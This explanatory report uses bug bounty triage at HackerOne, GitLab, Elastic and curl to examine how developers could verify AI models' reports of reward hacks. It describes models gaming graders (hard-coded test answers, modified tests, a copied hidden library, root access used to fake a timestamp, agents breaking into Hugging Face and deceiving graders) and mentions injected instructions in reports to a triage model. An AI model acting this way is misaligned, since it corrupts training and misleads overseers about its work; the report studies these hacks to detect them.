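# Bug Bounty Triage as a Model for Verifying Claimed Reward Hacks

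## Bug bounties, reward hacks and what it takes to verify a report

A bug bounty program is an organisation's standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of security flaws. The *bug bounty* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) security glossary covers payment for reports of any software error that might let an attacker in. Google has run such a program since 2010.

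Companies that train AI models set them tasks and score their attempts with a numerical reward, and models often find ways to collect the reward without doing the task. Some researchers, and at least one large developer, now want to reward models for reporting the flaws that make this possible. They would need a way to tell true reports from false ones. Bug bounty programs have long experience doing this with human reporters and ordinary software, but it is an open question how much of their practice would work for reports from AI models about flaws in their training.

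### How a bounty program works

The reporter is usually an independent security researcher who has found a flaw in somebody else's software. The vendor makes or runs the software and pays for the report. They often deal through a platform, a company such as HackerOne that receives the reports and may do the first round of checking. In *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partner agencies in four countries tell vendors that they can run a bounty themselves or hire an outside provider.

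The vendor first sets a scope (which systems researchers may test, and how) and a range of payments. According to HackerOne's *What Are Bug Bounties and How Do They Work?*, a researcher who finds a flaw then sends a report explaining the flaw, its potential impact and the steps needed to reproduce it. The vendor pays once someone has confirmed the flaw, and most programs pay more for more severe flaws. Engineers then fix the flaw and test the fix. Some programs are open to anyone, some admit only invited researchers, and some run for a few weeks around a product launch. CISA and its partners add that researchers should exploit a flaw only as far as they must to confirm that it exists.

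Triage means deciding whether a report is real, in scope and new, how serious it is, and who must act on it. HackerOne sells this as a service. Its analysts talk to both the researcher and the customer, suggest a severity and a payment, and write up the steps to reproduce the flaw. *HackerOne Process*, part of the software company GitLab's public handbook, lists the people involved, including HackerOne's triage team, GitLab's own security response engineers, and the product manager and development manager of whichever feature has the flaw. So the person who first reruns an exploit may not know what the feature is for.

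Google paid over $17 million in bug bounties to more than 700 researchers in 2025, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. That is over 40% more than in 2024 and averages roughly $24,000 per researcher. Ellis (2026), in *Needle problem?*, writes that sending a report now takes almost no effort because of AI, and that good and bad reports have both increased about tenfold. Ellis describes triage queues that are failing under the load.

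### Training environments and reward hacks

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes higher-reward attempts more likely. A training environment consists of a task, a setting in which the model attempts it, and a grader that assigns the reward. The grader may be a set of tests, some other program, or a second model acting as judge.

ZeroPath, a security company, describes a common coding environment in which the model receives a repository with one failing test and edits the source code. The grader then runs the test suite, and if the tests pass, training reinforces the edits. This setup is attractive because a program can check the result in about a second. ZeroPath cites a talk in which OpenAI mentioned running over 7 billion agent trajectories (complete attempts by a model) in a few weeks, for cybersecurity skills alone. People can't read that many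 attempts, so developers have to trust the grader.

A small example shows how that trust can fail. Suppose the task is to write a function, `roman(n)`, that converts any whole number from 1 to 3999 into Roman numerals. The grader tries the function on four numbers (4, 9, 40 and 1994) and gives a reward of 1 if all four answers are right, and 0 otherwise. The model submits this:

```python
def roman(n):
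    answers = {4: "IV", 9: "IX", 40: "XL", 1994: "MCMXCIV"}
    return answers.get(n, "")
```

All four tests pass and the reward is 1. But `roman` returns an empty string for 5 and for the other 3,994 numbers outside the table. A correct converter also gets a reward of 1, so a developer who sees only the reward cannot tell the two apart, and training reinforces both equally.

The submission is a reward hack, meaning behaviour that earns high reward without doing the task as intended. The task is a hackable task, one whose grader accepts at least one wrong solution. The flaw belongs to the environment and is there whether or not any model ever uses it, which is why somebody could report it without exploiting it for reward. (The use of a table is beside the point, incidentally. A table with all 3,999 entries would be clumsy and perfectly correct.)

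Real cases are often more elaborate. In a 2025 background note on cheating in evaluations, NIST described models that modified the tests or the scoring code, models that looked up benchmark answers online, and coding agents that searched a repository's version history for information about later changes to the code. When the evaluation company Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, a platform that hosts many benchmarks, model performance dropped by about 15%. In an August 2026 technical report, OpenAI described an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent could send inputs to the hidden library and compare outputs. It found a way to write files into the place that held the library, copied the original into its submission, and received positive reward.

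Such hacks interfere with measuring models as well as training them. Fortune (2026) reported that METR, which measures how long AI models can work on their own, could not confidently assess the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model tried to cheat so often. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a 2026 conference paper, cites earlier findings that models which learn to reward hack can become misaligned more broadly.

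### Why pay a model for a report?

In the Roman numeral task, an honest converter earns a reward of 1. The four-entry table also earns 1 and takes less work. A model that submits a note saying "your grader only tries four numbers" instead of a function fails the tests and earns 0. Ordinary training therefore discourages the only response that would help the developer fix the environment. A bounty would change this by giving a reward greater than 1 for a valid report.

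Several people proposed versions of this idea in 2026. In a February proposal, a model could flag a task as hackable during training and explain how, earning somewhat more than full marks if the developer accepted the report. This was meant as an alternative to the method in *Inoculation prompting*, which instructs models to misbehave during training so that they behave better afterwards. A second proposal followed the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI agents broke into that platform while looking for answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. The model would finish its attempt, see its score, and then either keep the score or file a bug report worth more. The developer would repair the environment and send the model back in. The two schemes differ in what a report should contain and how to discourage false ones, and neither proposer had tested the idea. OpenAI has gone further,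 at least in stated policy. It wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 26, 2026) that it is expanding its use of graders that look at how a model did a task as well as whether it did. It said these graders reward models for correctly identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The rewards depend on establishing that the model is correct, and OpenAI did not explain in the post how a grader does this.

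A task can also be broken because it has no legitimate solution. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to save a social media post so that its "updated" time showed noon on a particular date, but the interface had no control for setting the time. The agent discovered that its browser had root privileges (full control of the machine), used them to change the time, and earned positive reward. The useful report would have been that the task was impossible with the tools provided. Tasks that seemed impossible also mattered in the July incident. No OpenAI model had ever correctly answered 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Impossibility is hard to prove, though, because it requires ruling out every legitimate solution, whereas a single example is enough to prove that a grader can be cheated.

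The second claim is therefore a good one to reward, even though a developer would presumably rather learn about the model's goals than about a hole in one grader. If a model confesses that it cares about reward and not about working code, no program can check whether that is true. The developer can compare the confession with the model's behaviour or written reasoning. OpenAI's investigators read such reasoning after the July incident and found the models highly explicit about their attempts to deceive automated graders. This evidence is useful but indirect, and much of it is text from the same model. If the developer rewarded confessions, training would favour whichever ones sounded convincing, whether or not they were true.

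If a model reports that "your grader gives full reward to a four-entry table," the developer can check the claim by running its own grader. The result does not depend on the model's sincerity, and a second person who runs the same code in the same environment should get the same result. Bounty programs already rely on this. CISA and its partners suggest that vendors consider accepting anonymous reports, which would make little sense if vendors had to judge the reporter's character. Similarly, the developer can leave the model's motives unsettled. NIST argues that the validity of a measurement depends on whether a solution violated the evaluator's intent, not on whether the model understood that it did.

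A model with bad aims could still file excellent bug reports, so a record of valid reports is weak evidence about its goals. If the check used to verify reports is easy to fool, a bounty also trains models to fool it, and the developer has added a second hackable grader to the first.

### Two conditions

A report of a reward hack makes two claims about some submission:

1. The grader gives it high reward.
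2. It does not do the task as intended.

The test examined here is to rerun the reported exploit and confirm both that the grader rewards the solution and that the solution fails the intended task. If the grader rewards a solution that does the task, the solution is honest and the report is a false alarm. If the solution fails the task and the grader doesn't reward it, the model has merely got the task wrong. An over-strict grader has the reverse flaw of rejecting correct solutions. For example, a grader that expected "IIII" for 4, as on many clock faces, would give 0 to a Roman numeral converter that correctly returned "IV". This flaw also deserves a report, but of a different kind.

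The two claims need different evidence. For the first, the developer runs the four-entry table through the grader and reads off the reward. The grader can't settle the second, because it has already passed the table, so the developer needs some other standard, such as more inputs, a solution already accepted as correct, or a person who knows what the task was for. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the research group EleutherAI, makes the same separation by measuring hacking as the difference between the rewards from a secure and an insecure verifier. In the Roman numeral example, the original grader gives the table 1 and a verifier that tries all 3,999 numbers gives it 0, so the gap is 1. A genuine converter gets 1 from both, so its gap is 0. A developer who had a secure verifier would presumably already be training with it, unless it was too slow or too expensive to run on every attempt.

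A security exploit tends to be easier to verify than a reward hack. When a researcher shows that a stranger can open another customer's invoices, the demonstration itself reveals most of the problem. A high reward doesn't show that anything is wrong, because good work earns one too.

The four-entry table is still an easy case to verify, because one extra input exposes its wrong output. The copied library gives right answers on every input because it is the original. The problem is how the agent got those answers, and showing that requires comparing a record of what it did with a statement of what it was allowed to do. The published grader for ExploitGym, the evaluation behind the July incident, tries to check both that the agent found the right "flag" (a secret string that serves as the answer) and that it did so by exploiting the intended vulnerability. OpenAI's internal version checked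 only the flag, so an agent that stole it would have scored as well as one that exploited the intended vulnerability. Even with both checks, someone has to decide which methods are legitimate, and OpenAI concedes that this is difficult in training, because developers often want a capable agent to find hidden shortcuts.

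## What a report must contain and how triage handles it

In *The View from the Other Side*, Pohekar writes from experience as a HackerOne analyst that analysts sometimes open an application for the first time to check a report about it. If the researcher leaves out a sign-in link or a setup step, the analyst has to stop and ask for it.

According to HackerOne's *Quality Reports*, a good report has a specific title, numbered steps, the expected and actual results, an explanation of the harm an attacker could do, and supporting material such as screenshots. A suggested fix is optional. HackerOne's example is a stored cross-site scripting flaw, in which a user saves a short script in the "About Me" field of a profile page and the script runs in the browser of anyone who views the profile. The site should have removed the script, and an attacker could use the flaw to take over other users' sessions.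 Google accepts less detail, and the model report in its *Help us quickly reproduce the bug* has only four steps and one sentence naming the flaw. Google advises researchers to follow their own steps before sending them.

### From submission to decision

Suppose a researcher sends the profile-page report to a vendor that uses HackerOne for the first checks and handles the rest as GitLab does. The researcher fills in the form described in HackerOne's *Submitting Reports*, which involves selecting the asset and weakness types, optionally proposing a severity, and writing a proof of concept (the steps, input or code that show the flaw exists).

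An AI agent reads the report first, typically within 5 to 15 minutes, according to HackerOne's *How Hai Triage Works*. It sends a promising report straight to the analysts who validate it and leaves an unclear one for a human intake analyst. HackerOne's documentation is inconsistent about what else the agent may do. In the same guide, the agent can close a report or ask the researcher for more information when it is confident enough, but in HackerOne's *Agentic Signal Enrichment*, the AI only makes recommendations and a human applies every decision. The two documents may describe different versions or settings.

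The agent checks whether the report is in scope. GitLab sometimes opens an issue for an out-of-scope report if its engineers can act on it, but pays no bounty.

The agent also looks for duplicates. According to HackerOne's *Agentic Duplicate Detection*, it searches earlier reports by keyword, meaning and technical details such as the affected web address, then compares the type of flaw, the target, the method and the root cause. It treats two flaws of the same type at different addresses on one site as separate, even if the same careless programming caused both. But HackerOne's *Report States* allows a vendor to close several reports as duplicates when one fix resolves them all.

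GitLab pays for some useful duplicates. If the later report shows a greater impact, GitLab pays the second reporter the difference between the two awards. If it leads GitLab to realise that it wrongly dismissed the first report, GitLab reopens that report and pays the second reporter for drawing attention to it.

If a report lacks information the analyst needs, the analyst moves the report to "Needs More Info" and asks the researcher for it in a comment. After 30 days in that state, the report closes automatically, without hurting the researcher's reputation score. The analyst can also ask the vendor questions in comments the researcher can't see.

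Then someone has to reproduce the flaw. HackerOne has an agent for this too, which follows the reported steps in an isolated browser and takes screenshots. Its result is successful, unsuccessful (it followed the steps and the flaw didn't appear) or inconclusive (it couldn't complete the attempt). The result for the profile-page report would be inconclusive, because the steps begin with logging in and the agent only handles flaws that need no login. So an analyst would log in, save the script and view the profile from a second account.

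Older advice put reproduction before the duplicate search. Bacchus, in *Bug Bounty or Bust! The Art of Triage*, told vendors to check scope and reproducibility first, then whether the flaw was worth fixing, and then whether anyone had already reported it. Software can now search for duplicates in minutes, so it presumably makes sense to do that before anyone sets up a test account.

After reproducing the flaw, the analyst suggests a severity and an award. The usual severity scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns a few judgments about a flaw into a number from 0 to 10. GitLab's handbook gives the example of a flaw that an attacker can exploit over a network, with some difficulty, and without an account or anyone else's help. The flaw exposes a little confidential data and slightly disrupts the service. Its score under CVSS 3.1 is 4.8, which is medium severity.

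The analyst also writes a summary for the vendor. According to HackerOne's *Hai Triage Summary*, analysts remove unnecessary steps from the researcher's account, add missing ones, and give more context on severity and impact. The report then moves to "Pending program review" or, with some vendors, straight to "Triaged". Pohekar warns researchers not to confuse the two, because "Pending program review" means only that an analyst has reproduced the issue. The vendor may still close the report if it already knew about the issue.

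At GitLab, a security engineer on rotation takes over. The engineers usually trust HackerOne's validation and repeat it only when they need to look further into the severity or impact. When a demonstration depends on a web page that the researcher hosts, the engineers build their own exploit in case the researcher's is malicious. The engineer calculates the CVSS score, copies the report into GitLab's issue tracker with a due date and the steps to reproduce the flaw, and notifies the product manager and engineering manager. For low- and medium-severity reports, software copies the report and notifies the managers, and an engineer checks the score afterwards. If the engineers can't reproduce a flaw, they should ideally wait to involve the product team, since without reliable steps nobody can find the cause or test a fix.

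HackerOne's analysts can close an invalid report themselves, but GitLab decides whether to accept a valid one and what to pay. One colleague must approve the award for a low- or medium-severity flaw, and two must approve it for a high- or critical-severity flaw. A researcher who disagrees with the outcome can request mediation. HackerOne's *Post-Submission Guide* gives provisional timings of about two to four business days for triage, another four to ten days for the vendor's review, and payment around two weeks after submission.

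The report stays open as "Triaged" while the vendor works on a fix, and may pass through "Retesting" while the researcher checks it. It ends in one of five closed states, which also determine what happens to the researcher's reputation score on HackerOne:

| Closed state | Meaning | Change in reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | The vendor has fixed the flaw | +7 |
| Informative | The information is valid but needs no action, for example because the vendor accepts the risk | 0 |
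| Duplicate | Somebody already reported the flaw, or the vendor already knew of it | +2 if the original was resolved, 0 if informative, −5 if not applicable |
| Not Applicable | There is no valid issue that anyone can reproduce | −5 |
| Spam | The report doesn't describe a legitimate vulnerability, or is abusive or incomprehensible | −10 |

A researcher who finds something real that the vendor doesn't care about therefore loses nothing.

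### Elastic's automated triage

Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* (Kakavas, 2026) describes how the company, which makes search and security software, now has AI agents do most of this work before one of its engineers looks at a report. A senior security engineer needs 30 to 60 minutes for a typical report. The system handles only reports that HackerOne's own AI has marked as worth validating.

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, first takes each report through eight stages:

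1. Summarise the claim, including the product, version, type of flaw and supposed impact.
2. Decide whether the behaviour is a security flaw or a feature that the researcher has misunderstood.
3. Ask who could realistically exploit it, and whether they would gain anything they didn't already have.
4. Check that Elastic still maintains the product and version.
5. Calculate a CVSS score independently.
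6. Decide whether the system can reproduce the flaw automatically, and in what setup.
7. Recommend reproducing the report, accepting it as theoretical, rejecting it, or asking for more information.
8. Re-examine the analysis for signs that it has adopted the researcher's view, and for consistency with similar past reports.

The second and third stages depend on knowing Elastic's products. Some features send web requests to addresses that a user supplies. This would be a well-known kind of vulnerability in most software, but in Elastic's it is a flaw only if somebody gets around a restriction on those requests or triggers them without the necessary permission. Similarly, an attack that requires administrator rights may gain the attacker nothing, because an administrator can already do the same things legitimately. Elastic wrote rules for such cases and gave the model the share of past reports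 in each category that engineers had accepted. These rules and rates improved accuracy more than any other change.

A separate Claude process then reviews the report and must form its own view before it sees the first analysis. It can agree, adjust details or disagree. If it disagrees, the system stops and sends the report to an engineer with both opinions. In testing, this review caught inflated severity scores, overlooked rules and similar mistakes in roughly 15% of cases. Elastic considers the researcher's framing the biggest source of incorrect triage, by people as well as by models. In early versions, over 30% of analyses repeated the report's language without checking it independently.

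If the analysis recommends reproduction, the system starts a second virtual machine, installs the relevant Elastic products in one of six standard configurations, and runs the researcher's steps in a container with no internet access and a five-minute limit. The machine that did the analysis never runs the researcher's code. Both machines shut down after 30 minutes and keep nothing. Elastic is more worried about a report that contains instructions to the model, such as to raise the severity or approve a payment, than about an exploit escaping, so the agents can't take any action outside the system. They write their findings to storage, and a separate program posts them as an internal comment on HackerOne. A human engineer reads the comment and decides whether to accept the report, reply to the researcher or run the process again.

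Analysis costs $0.50 to $1.15 per report and reproduction another $0.80 to $4.90, mostly for the use of Claude. Elastic puts the cost of a typical report at roughly $2. The analysis rejects about 70% of reports before reproduction. The system confirms about half of the claims it tries to reproduce. When it can't confirm a claim, the researcher has often tested an old version that Elastic has since patched. In other cases, the supposed flaw is normal behaviour for the researcher's configuration.

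Elastic gives two conflicting figures for how often it attempts reproduction, about 30% of all reports and about 40% of the reports that pass analysis. If only 30% pass, the second figure comes to 12% of all reports. The system would confirm about 15 of every 100 reports on the first figure and about 6 on the second. The average cost would be between $0.74 and $2.62 on the first and between $0.60 and $1.74 on the second, so the $2 estimate fits the first better. Neither range includes the time of the engineer who makes the final decision.

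To measure accuracy, Elastic ran the system on 764 old reports and compared its recommendations with human analysts' decisions. The two matched 85% of the time and differed on about 115 reports. Elastic reported these figures itself and hasn't yet published results for new reports. It also tuned the rules on its entire history of more than 3,300 reports, and doesn't state that it kept the 764 separate. If most of the 764 were rejections, a system that rejected everything would also have scored quite well.

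Results from an earlier sample of 300 reports suggest that the system is less reliable when it accepts a report. Five rounds of tuning raised accuracy on that sample from 75% to 84%, and precision from 52% to 68%. Precision here is presumably the share of reports accepted by the system that humans had also accepted. If so, humans had rejected nearly a third of the reports the system accepted after the tuning. When Elastic ran the system on the full history, it found two problems that the sample had not revealed: the system accepted too many reports of injection flaws and was too strict with reports of cross-site scripting. A developer starting a bounty for reward hacks would have no such history to learn from, at least at first.

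Scoring a system on its agreement with past decisions also rewards it for repeating their mistakes. If an engineer once dismissed a real flaw, a system that spots the flaw loses a point. *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage* describes a similar system at the software company Splunk. In it, Nitu asks whether a claim of 99% confidence would refer to agreement with a reviewer, correct verdicts on a test set, or a model's high rating of its own answer. Nitu's system needs positive proof before it dismisses a report as a duplicate or a false alarm, and posts no verdict without it. This is a sensible precaution, because people rarely look again at a report they have closed. Reproduction depends much less on past judgment, because it tests whether the script runs in another user's browser.

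### The form of a reward hack report

Much of the format of a security report carries over to reward hacks, with the environment and its version replacing the affected product and the reward replacing the observed effect. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) cites earlier research on ordinary software bugs, in which developers most valued steps to reproduce the bug, a comparison of observed and expected behaviour, and a specific diagnosis.

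Some evidence indicates that models can write such reports. Gomez gave eight models nine coding problems with defective graders and, in some runs, a tool for reporting problems with the tests. A judge model compared each report with a list of confirmed defects and rated how well the reporter understood the defect, from vague unease, to naming the mechanism, to naming both the mechanism and the fix. Of the reports made with the tool, 99.4% identified a confirmed defect, compared with 85.8% of the concerns that monitoring picked up in the models' reasoning and code comments.

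However, Gomez offered the tool only on problems with known defects, so the result doesn't show how often models would complain about a sound grader. Those graders also rejected valid solutions or used incorrect test data, whereas a reward hack report has to show that a wrong solution passes. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) defines an exploit as a patch (a proposed change to the code) that passes the tests but behaves differently from the "gold patch", the solution accepted as correct. A reporter can meet this definition by naming an input on which the two differ, such as 5 for the four-entry table of Roman numerals.

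Under the February 2026 proposal for letting models flag hackable tasks, the model would describe the hack and supply two short submissions. Both should plainly fail the task and differ by only a few lines, but only one should be graded as passing. Those lines are the hack, and a judge model would check that they match the description.

In the Roman numeral task, the passing submission could be the four-entry table, with entries for 4, 9, 40 and 1994. The failing one could replace the entry for 1994 with a correct entry for 1995. Each function converts four of the 3,999 numbers correctly, so neither is a better converter. But the grader tests 1994 and not 1995, so the first function earns 1 and the second earns 0. If the model had sent only the first, the developer might suspect that the grader gives full reward to any submission. The pair shows that the reward depends on correct answers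 for the numbers in the test.

The pair is convincing only if both submissions fail the task. A correct converter and a copy of it with one typo also differ by a line and earn 1 and 0, but they show only that the grader works. The format also suits some hacks better than others. A judge who saw only the copied library's code, for instance, would have no reason to think it should fail.

A report could instead contain written instructions for another model to follow. For the Roman numeral task, the instructions might be "return the right answers for 4, 9, 40 and 1994, and an empty string for everything else". Instructions are better for hacks that involve a series of actions. The agent that used root privileges to change the time on a post could explain how it got the privileges and what it did with them, which a pair of finished posts would not show.

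The outcome is harder to interpret, though. The second model may fail because the instructions are wrong or because it followed them badly, and it may succeed by finding a different hack or by doing the task as intended. A developer can reduce the last risk by choosing a model too weak to do the task unaided. The February proposal uses a second model only when the reporter's own demonstration doesn't work. The developer then gives the report to a model trained to be good at reward hacking, and judges check whether any hack it finds matches the report.

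### A sample report

Here is a report for the Roman numeral task that combines the pair with an input that the passing submission gets wrong. The environment's name and version are made up.

```text
TITLE
Roman numeral grader gives full reward to a table of four answers

ENVIRONMENT
roman-numerals, version 1.3, no changes made

AFFECTED TASKS
int-to-roman. I have not checked other tasks that use the same grader.

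TASK AS STATED
Write roman(n), which converts any whole number from 1 to 3999.

The first step is to start a fresh copy of the environment, submit A and record the reward. The next is to do the same with B in another fresh copy. The last is to run roman(5) outside the grader, using submission A.

SUBMISSION A
def roman(n):
    answers = {4: "IV", 9: "IX", 40: "XL", 1994: "MCMXCIV"}
    return answers.get(n, "")

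SUBMISSION B
def roman(n):
    answers = {4: "IV", 9: "IX", 40: "XL", 1995: "MCMXCV"}
    return answers.get(n, "")

EXPECTED REWARD      A: 0    B: 0
OBSERVED REWARD      A: 1    B: 0

EXPECTED OUTPUT OF roman(5)      "V"
OBSERVED OUTPUT OF roman(5)      ""

CAUSE
The grader tries only 4, 9, 40 and 1994.

IMPACT
Any function that is right about those four numbers gets full
reward, whatever it does with the other 3,995.

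SUGGESTED FIX
Test all 3,999 numbers.
```

"Expected reward" means the reward a grader would give if it enforced the task as stated. The version number keeps the developer from rejecting a true report because someone has since repaired the grader, or from spending time on an outdated one, as Elastic often has to. The fresh copies keep a submission that alters the environment, for example by rewriting the test file, from changing the result of the next one.

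A report lists the affected tasks so that triagers can check for duplicates. Suppose 500 tasks share a grader that tries only four fixed inputs. If the developer applied HackerOne's rule about different addresses, each task would count as a separate flaw, and a model that could collect 500 bounties would have little reason to mention the common cause. It seems better to count them as one flaw if one repair would fix them all.

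Rewarding only the first report would also work badly in training, where a model attempts the same task many times. If ten of 64 attempts reported the same flaw and only one received the bounty, training would treat the other nine as worse for doing the same thing. The developer should probably reward every matching report that arrives before the repair.

A request for more information would also work differently. A human researcher can come back to a report weeks later, but a model's attempt ends when it submits its work. The February proposal therefore lets the judges question a copy of the model that starts from the end of the reporting process, with everything it had seen and written still in its context. The developer could then ask how the model knew which four numbers the grader tries and get an answer immediately, though the answer would need checking like the rest of the report.

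## Filtering out invalid reports

Refuting a report takes much more work than sending one. Elastic's analysts, for example, spend most of their time on reports that they end up closing as informative or not applicable. Ellis, who helped build the triage queues at Bugcrowd, another bounty platform, points out that an analyst can close obvious junk at once. A report that looks real can take a skilled person an hour to disprove.

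Ellis cites figures from a conference talk about Microsoft's queue. Microsoft now receives around 10,000 reports a month, ten times as many as before, and an engineer needs at least an hour to establish that a reported flaw doesn't exist. The share of reports with nothing to fix has fallen from a peak of 42% to 24%, but that is still about 2,400 reports a month. At an hour each, checking them is full-time work for about 15 engineers.

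In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), the software developer Daniel Stenberg quotes an example from the company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan.

### The cost of finding a valid report

Suppose that triage takes 45 minutes per report and 5% of reports are valid. The team must review 20 reports on average to find a valid one, which takes 15 hours. In general, the time needed to find a valid report is the triage time per report divided by the share of reports that are valid, so at 15% valid it would be 5 hours.

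Suppose the team uses an automatic filter to screen reports before analysts review them. Of 1,000 reports, 50 are valid, and reviewing them all without the filter would take 750 hours. The filter rejects 80% of the invalid reports and, by mistake, 10% of the valid ones. That leaves 190 invalid reports and 45 valid ones, which take about 176 hours to review, or just under 4 hours per valid report. The team saves 574 hours and loses five valid reports, which is about 115 hours saved for each valid report lost. Ignoring the cost of running it, the filter is worth having if losing a valid report does less harm, on average, than losing 115 hours of an analyst's time.

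Wrongly rejecting a real report is probably acceptable when the flaw is minor and in a feature nobody uses, but not when it lets a stranger take over a customer's machine. The 10% error rate doesn't show which kind of flaw the filter is rejecting. Ellis adds that a wrong rejection may also drive the researcher away by teaching them that reporting isn't worth the effort, and that the next person to find the flaw may not report it. Bugcrowd therefore designed its queues to put avoiding wrong rejections ahead of almost everything else, so analysts spent time on every plausible report. Ellis still thinks the principle is right, but it worked only while plausible false reports were rare.

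Researchers could do much of the filtering themselves by checking their findings before sending them, but they often have little reason to. Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags named this problem in the title of their 2016 paper, *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*. Suppose an unchecked finding has a 5% chance of earning $500 and costs $1 to send. Sending it earns the researcher $24 on average. Checking it first would take time, and the vendor would pay no more for a valid report. With a $26 penalty for each invalid report, researchers would lose money on average by sending unchecked findings.

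### Why vendors reject reports, and whether models can predict it

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues collected 9,942 public HackerOne reports, 1,400 of them invalid, for *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025). They classified the reasons for rejection using reports of information disclosure, the most common type of flaw in the collection.

Some of the rejected reports were wrong, impossible to reproduce, duplicates, or spam. But in most of the categories, the researcher had seen something real that the vendor had no reason to fix. For example, the software revealed a version number that was already public, or the exposed password was a placeholder for testing. In other cases, the behaviour was a deliberate trade-off between security and convenience, belonged to a third party's software, or required the attacker to have physical access to the machine. An analyst who followed the researcher's steps in cases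 like these would see the same thing the researcher did.

Zheng and colleagues then asked GPT-5 and DeepSeek to classify reports as valid or invalid from the text alone. They also trained RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model, on four-fifths of the reports and tested all three models on the rest. GPT-5 was right 82% of the time, but about 86% of the reports were valid, so a filter that accepted everything would have been right more often. GPT-5 caught only 27.5% of the invalid reports. The models had particular trouble with plausible reports about out-of-scope systems and reports that relied on screenshots or videos.

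Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-5 similar past reports, along with the reasons for any rejections, but tested this only on information disclosure reports. The share of invalid reports it caught rose from 29.3% to 85.6%, and the share of valid reports it wrongly rejected fell from 12.8% to 10.9%. Giving it the vendor's list of in-scope systems instead made it worse, and it wrongly rejected 23.2% of the valid reports.

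The table applies the measured error rates to the earlier example of 1,000 reports, 50 of them valid, at 45 minutes each.

| First filter | Invalid reports rejected | Valid reports wrongly rejected | Triage hours per valid report found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 15.0 |
| GPT-5, text only | 27.5% | 8.8% | 12.1 |
| DeepSeek, text only | 43.9% | 15.4% | 10.2 |
| RoBERTa, trained on past reports | 42.5% | 4.4% | 9.3 |
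| GPT-5 with similar past reports (information disclosure only) | 85.6% | 10.9% | 3.1 |

The last column is only a rough guide because public reports are not a random sample of all submitted reports, and a filter that works on one mix of invalid reports may fail on another. The mix can also change quickly, as it did at curl.

### What happened at curl

curl is a program and software library for transferring data over the internet. Stenberg, its lead developer, estimates that up to 30 billion copies are in use. The project started a bounty on HackerOne in April 2019 and confirmed 87 vulnerabilities through it, according to Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*. It paid researchers over $100,000, or roughly $1,150 per vulnerability.

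*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes a team of seven experienced maintainers triaging three or four reports a week. Somebody usually replied within an hour, but assessing a report took hours to several days and usually involved several of the maintainers.

In earlier years, more than 15% of reports were real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the figure fell below 5%, and many of the invalid ones were made up by AI. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) recounts Stenberg's favourite example, which arrived in May 2025. The reporter described an exploit in curl's handling of HTTP/3, a version of the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages, and supplied a proof of concept, setup instructions and debugger output. The function with the supposed flaw did not exist in curl, and the debugger session was fake. Stenberg admits he wasted far too much time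 on the report.

curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. It also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, which Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, soon called a mistake, and it was back on HackerOne in March. By then the reports had changed. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that fabricated reports were no longer a problem and that 15–16% of reports were again turning out to be vulnerabilities. But they were arriving about twice as often as in 2025. In Stenberg's weekly note of October 24, 2026, the rate had reached about ten a day over a weekend and the days after it. At 45 minutes each, ten reports would fill one person's working day, and Stenberg's own estimate is hours to days per report. Better reports take longer, because there is more in them to check.

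Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that all of the hundreds of reports from recent months involved AI. The reports are far too long but typically accurate, and they often include good code for reproducing the problem. They are weak on whether a problem is a vulnerability or an ordinary bug, which human reporters have always found difficult to judge too.

In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the maintainers confirmed five (11.1%), all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs and three weren't bugs. The last report had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it described. Some of the rejections occurred because the maintainers had recently raised their standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Among the ordinary reports that curl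 received earlier in 2026, about 43% described a bug that wasn't a vulnerability. If the confirmation rate from April has held, nearly 60% of those reports identified something that needed fixing.

By November 2026, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, almost as many as during the entire bounty program. Most were minor, but one of the 22 fixed in an October release was of high severity, which is rare for curl.

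The curl maintainers would like to dismiss the least serious reports without further work, but they can't. Vulnerabilities receive identifiers in a public catalogue called CVE, and if curl refuses to issue one for a real flaw, the reporter can appeal and somebody else will issue it (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). Many of the flaws need a combination of settings that no real application is likely to use, but they are still flaws. Since October 26, curl has asked researchers to report anything below high severity in public, where outsiders can help assess it. The maintainers could quickly place over 90% of past submissions in that group. Each report takes as much work as before, and attackers get a little longer to exploit the flaws, but more people share the work.

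### What vendors have tried

Requiring a proof of concept, the most obvious remedy, does little good if nobody runs the proof. The fabricated HTTP/3 report included one. The requirement also doesn't separate vulnerabilities from harmless bugs, since a script can demonstrate either, as the batch from Anthropic's scanner shows. HWSW's *Az AI slop teljesen felborítja a bug bounty gazdaságtanát* (2026) reports that by March, Google's bounty for open-source software was receiving both reports of attacks that could not happen and reports of real bugs with no bearing on security. Google demanded more extensive proof for some projects and stopped paying for flaws in others. In October it stopped accepting new reports of product vulnerabilities until early 2027, because automated submissions had jumped and the great majority were invalid. It is unclear how many of those included a working proof, so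 the case shows only that the requirement wasn't enough, not that it failed.

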